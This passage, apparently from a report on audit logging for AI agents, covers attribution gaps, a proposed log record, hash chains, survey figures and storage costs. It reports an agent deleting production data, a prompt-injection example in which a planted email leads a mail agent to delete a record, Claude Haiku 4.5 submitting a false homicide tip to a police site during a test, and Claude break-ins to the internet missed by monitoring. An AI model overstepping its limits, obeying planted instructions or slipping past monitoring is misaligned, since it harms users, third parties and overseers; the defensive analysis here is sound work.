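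| Payment repeated after a crash | Maria and her assistant (inferred) | Bob, who caused the crash | That both payments used one approval |
| Philadelphia police tip | A member of the public (inferred) | Claude Haiku 4.5, in an Anthropic test | That an AI model wrote the tip |

How much an investigator could reconstruct depended mainly on what other evidence existed. Cloudflare reconstructed the Drift theft to the second because Salesforce had also logged network addresses and queries. ServiceNow customers can't use the conversation logs to rule out an earlier attack, because the logs can't show whether someone had spoofed a user. At PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, but its answer was weak evidence.

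### Four gaps in the records

Agents commonly share one account, as the support and billing agents shared "crm-prod". *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 43% of respondents said their organisations' agents used shared service accounts and 36% said agents had their own identities. An investigator can sometimes tell agents that share an account apart by network address, but not if they run on the same servers.

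In the same survey, 31% of respondents said agents acted under a human user's identity. If the log contains only the user's name, the company may blame the user for something the agent did. The user could also delete a record and blame the agent, and the log would not show that this was a lie.

Even when good records exist, they may belong to different companies. In the PocketOS case, the model provider (Anthropic) may have the text that went into the model and the call that came out, the agent's software (Cursor) has the session, and the service (Railway) has the request it received. Each company may use its own request numbers and delete its logs on a different schedule, and none has to share its logs with the others. Without a shared request number, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when an agent sends many similar calls in a second.

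The last thing missing from the record is the text that prompted the call. Bargury could recover the issue planted at Cline only because a public archive had kept a copy. Private email has no such archive, so an attacker who can delete the message may remove the only evidence of the instruction.

### A minimum record

To close these gaps, a record needs to include the user's identity, the specific agent run, the chain of delegation, the exact arguments, any approval, the source of the instruction and the result.

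Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise her unread email. The assistant starts a mail agent, which reads a planted instruction in one message and deletes record 4471. The entry could look like this:

```
request      9d4e, 14:02:07
user         maria
agent        mail-agent, run 7c20
delegation   maria > assistant (run 51be) > mail-agent (run 7c20)
arguments    delete_record, record=4471
approval     none
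source       maria, 14:01:12: "Summarise my unread email"
             email 8832, outside sender, read 14:02:03
result       database-server: 1 record deleted
```

Maria didn't ask for a deletion, and nobody approved one. The investigator opens email 8832 and finds the instruction to delete. The agent's software also sent the request number to the database, so the investigator can find the matching database entry and confirm that the deletion happened.

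Without the source, the entry would suggest that Maria had ordered the deletion. Yet the source is the easiest part to leave out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends tying each action to the agent, the person or system that started it, the authorization at the time and the environment. A company could follow that advice fully and still not record email 8832 as the source.

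Surapani and colleagues clarify the distinction with two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other where content came from and where it can flow. An ordinary access log covers a little of the first and usually none of the second. Their description of a call also includes the delegated scope, which is useful because it shows whether the mail agent had permission to delete records.

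The source of a tool call is the hardest part to record well. The software can list everything the model had read before it wrote the call, but can't identify which item caused it. In a long session, that list may include hundreds of documents. The investigator could run the model again without a suspicious email and see whether it still tries to delete the record. Models can respond differently to the same input, so this would take many runs and would show only that the email was a likely cause.

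Log entries are safer when a broker or other software outside the model writes them. If the mail agent can write its own log, an attacker who controls the agent can add a request that Maria never made.

NIST has not prescribed a record like this and is still inviting comments. The user, delegation and approval fields would help tie an action to a human's authorization, which is one of the questions in the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Logging an agent's "intent", another question in the paper, is harder. A log can include Maria's request and any reasoning the model wrote, but neither proves why the model acted.

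### What a hash chain can detect

A company can't easily make a log impossible to change, but it can make later changes detectable with a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1 ‖ entry 2)
h3 = H(h2 ‖ entry 3)
```

Suppose entry 2 records the deletion of 4471, and an employee later changes "delete" to "read". The new text doesn't produce h2. The employee can calculate a new h2, but h3 depended on the old one, so h3 and every later hash have to change too. Removing entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 has the same effect.

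An employee who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain to the end. The company therefore needs to keep a recent hash somewhere the employee can't change it, for instance with an outside auditor. If the auditor received h3 at 15:00, the altered log will produce a different value for h3, and the auditor will know that someone changed it. The auditor still won't know what the original entry was unless somebody kept a copy. If the company sends a hash only once an hour, the employee can rewrite anything logged since the last one undetected.

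A hash chain preserves false entries along with true ones. At ServiceNow, it would have protected the false record that an administrator created the new account. It also can't detect an action that nobody logged. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a hash-chained log kept by PocketOS at a broker would have passed every hash check without containing the deletion.

To find missing entries, the company has to compare its log with another one. If the database lists 412 deletions for the day and the agents' log lists 411, someone should look for the deletion missing from the agents' log. This works only if the attacker can't alter both logs, which is a good reason to give them separate administrators.

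### A false tip found ten weeks later

A complete log is useful only if someone searches it properly. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but it had seen nobody and the page didn't contain a description.

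Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude was taking part in a test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

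The police had the tip and Anthropic had the transcript of the model writing it, but nobody connected them for more than two months. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026), 72 days after the model sent it. It notified the police nine days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

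The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but that was luck. The police couldn't reasonably have demanded proof of identity, because a tip line depends on witnesses who may not want to give their names. Anthropic was in a much better position to prevent the submission, by forbidding the model to submit forms or having a person approve each one. An automatic alert would not have stopped the tip, but with one, Anthropic could have warned the police the next morning.

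Most of the cases in the October report came from a review that began in July. The order in which Anthropic searched its records helps explain the delay. It first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins it had already disclosed, and only later for less serious ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

Anthropic's initial search for break-ins missed one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents. Anthropic relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in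 August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, and found an incident from January in it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Anthropic had a record of the January break-in for more than six months before anyone noticed it.

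Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably. Its new tools blocked every case in the report, according to Rijo, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. The report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't tell from it how often models behave this way.

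### How many organisations can trace an agent

Anthropic had transcripts to search, but only 28% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could reliably trace agents' actions across all their environments. Another 46% could in some environments, 9% could not at all, and 16% were unsure.

These figures come from *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, which the alliance, a non-profit organisation, released in February 2026. The alliance collected the 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

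Strata's summary describes the 28% as able to trace actions to "a human sponsor", but the alliance's wording is "a human or system", which is easier to satisfy. A company that could trace a deletion to its support system but not to Maria might have counted itself among the 28%, so the share that can find the responsible person may be lower.

Baron's survey, which the alliance ran in January 2026, had 228 responses. 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, but only 25% agreed strongly and the other 44% agreed somewhat. If "somewhat" means "in some environments", the two surveys produced almost the same result, although the 69% total seems to contradict the other survey.

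Baron's summary also has a misleading figure, that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" agents' activity from people's. In the detailed results, 32% could distinguish them *very* clearly, so the other 68% probably includes some that could do so fairly well. The sponsor, Aembit, sells identity software and helped write the questions.

Okta, another seller of identity products, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they had permission to do.

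All three sponsors benefit if companies worry about this problem, and all the results are people's opinions of their own organisations. Nobody asked the respondents to find out who had ordered a real deletion. I expect such a test would produce lower numbers, since people who have never investigated an agent may not know which records they lack.

### What fuller logs would cost

A log with full arguments and source text would also be worth stealing. The Drift intruder stole Cloudflare support tickets that contained 104 API tokens. If a support agent had read those tickets, its full log would contain a second copy of the tokens. Software can remove secrets in known formats before it writes a log entry, and can record a token's ID instead of the token, but it can't reliably recognise a password that a customer typed mid-sentence.

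Privacy is a harder problem, because the log would include messages from people who don't know that an agent read them. The company could store only the number of email 8832 and a hash of its text. An investigator could then check whether the email had changed, but couldn't use the hash to restore it if someone had deleted it. A plain hash also doesn't hide short, predictable text. Someone could find a salary by hashing every plausible figure until one matched, so the company should use a keyed hash and store the key elsewhere.

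Storage is a smaller obstacle. If a company's agents perform 10,000 tasks a day and read 200 kilobytes of text for each, they read 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Searching that text costs more, though Anthropic's first pass left only about 2% of its transcripts for Claude to review.

It makes more sense for a company to keep a short entry for every call, and to put the source text in a separate store that only investigators can open and that the company empties sooner than the log, than to keep full records only of calls that change something. Recording only those calls might save space and protect privacy, but the Drift intruder did most of the damage by reading, and Claude had to read private files before it could publish them from the Pac-Man repository.

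The company then has to decide how soon to delete its transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted them after 90 days, it would still have found the police tip, with 18 days to spare, but the transcript of the January break-in would have been gone by May.
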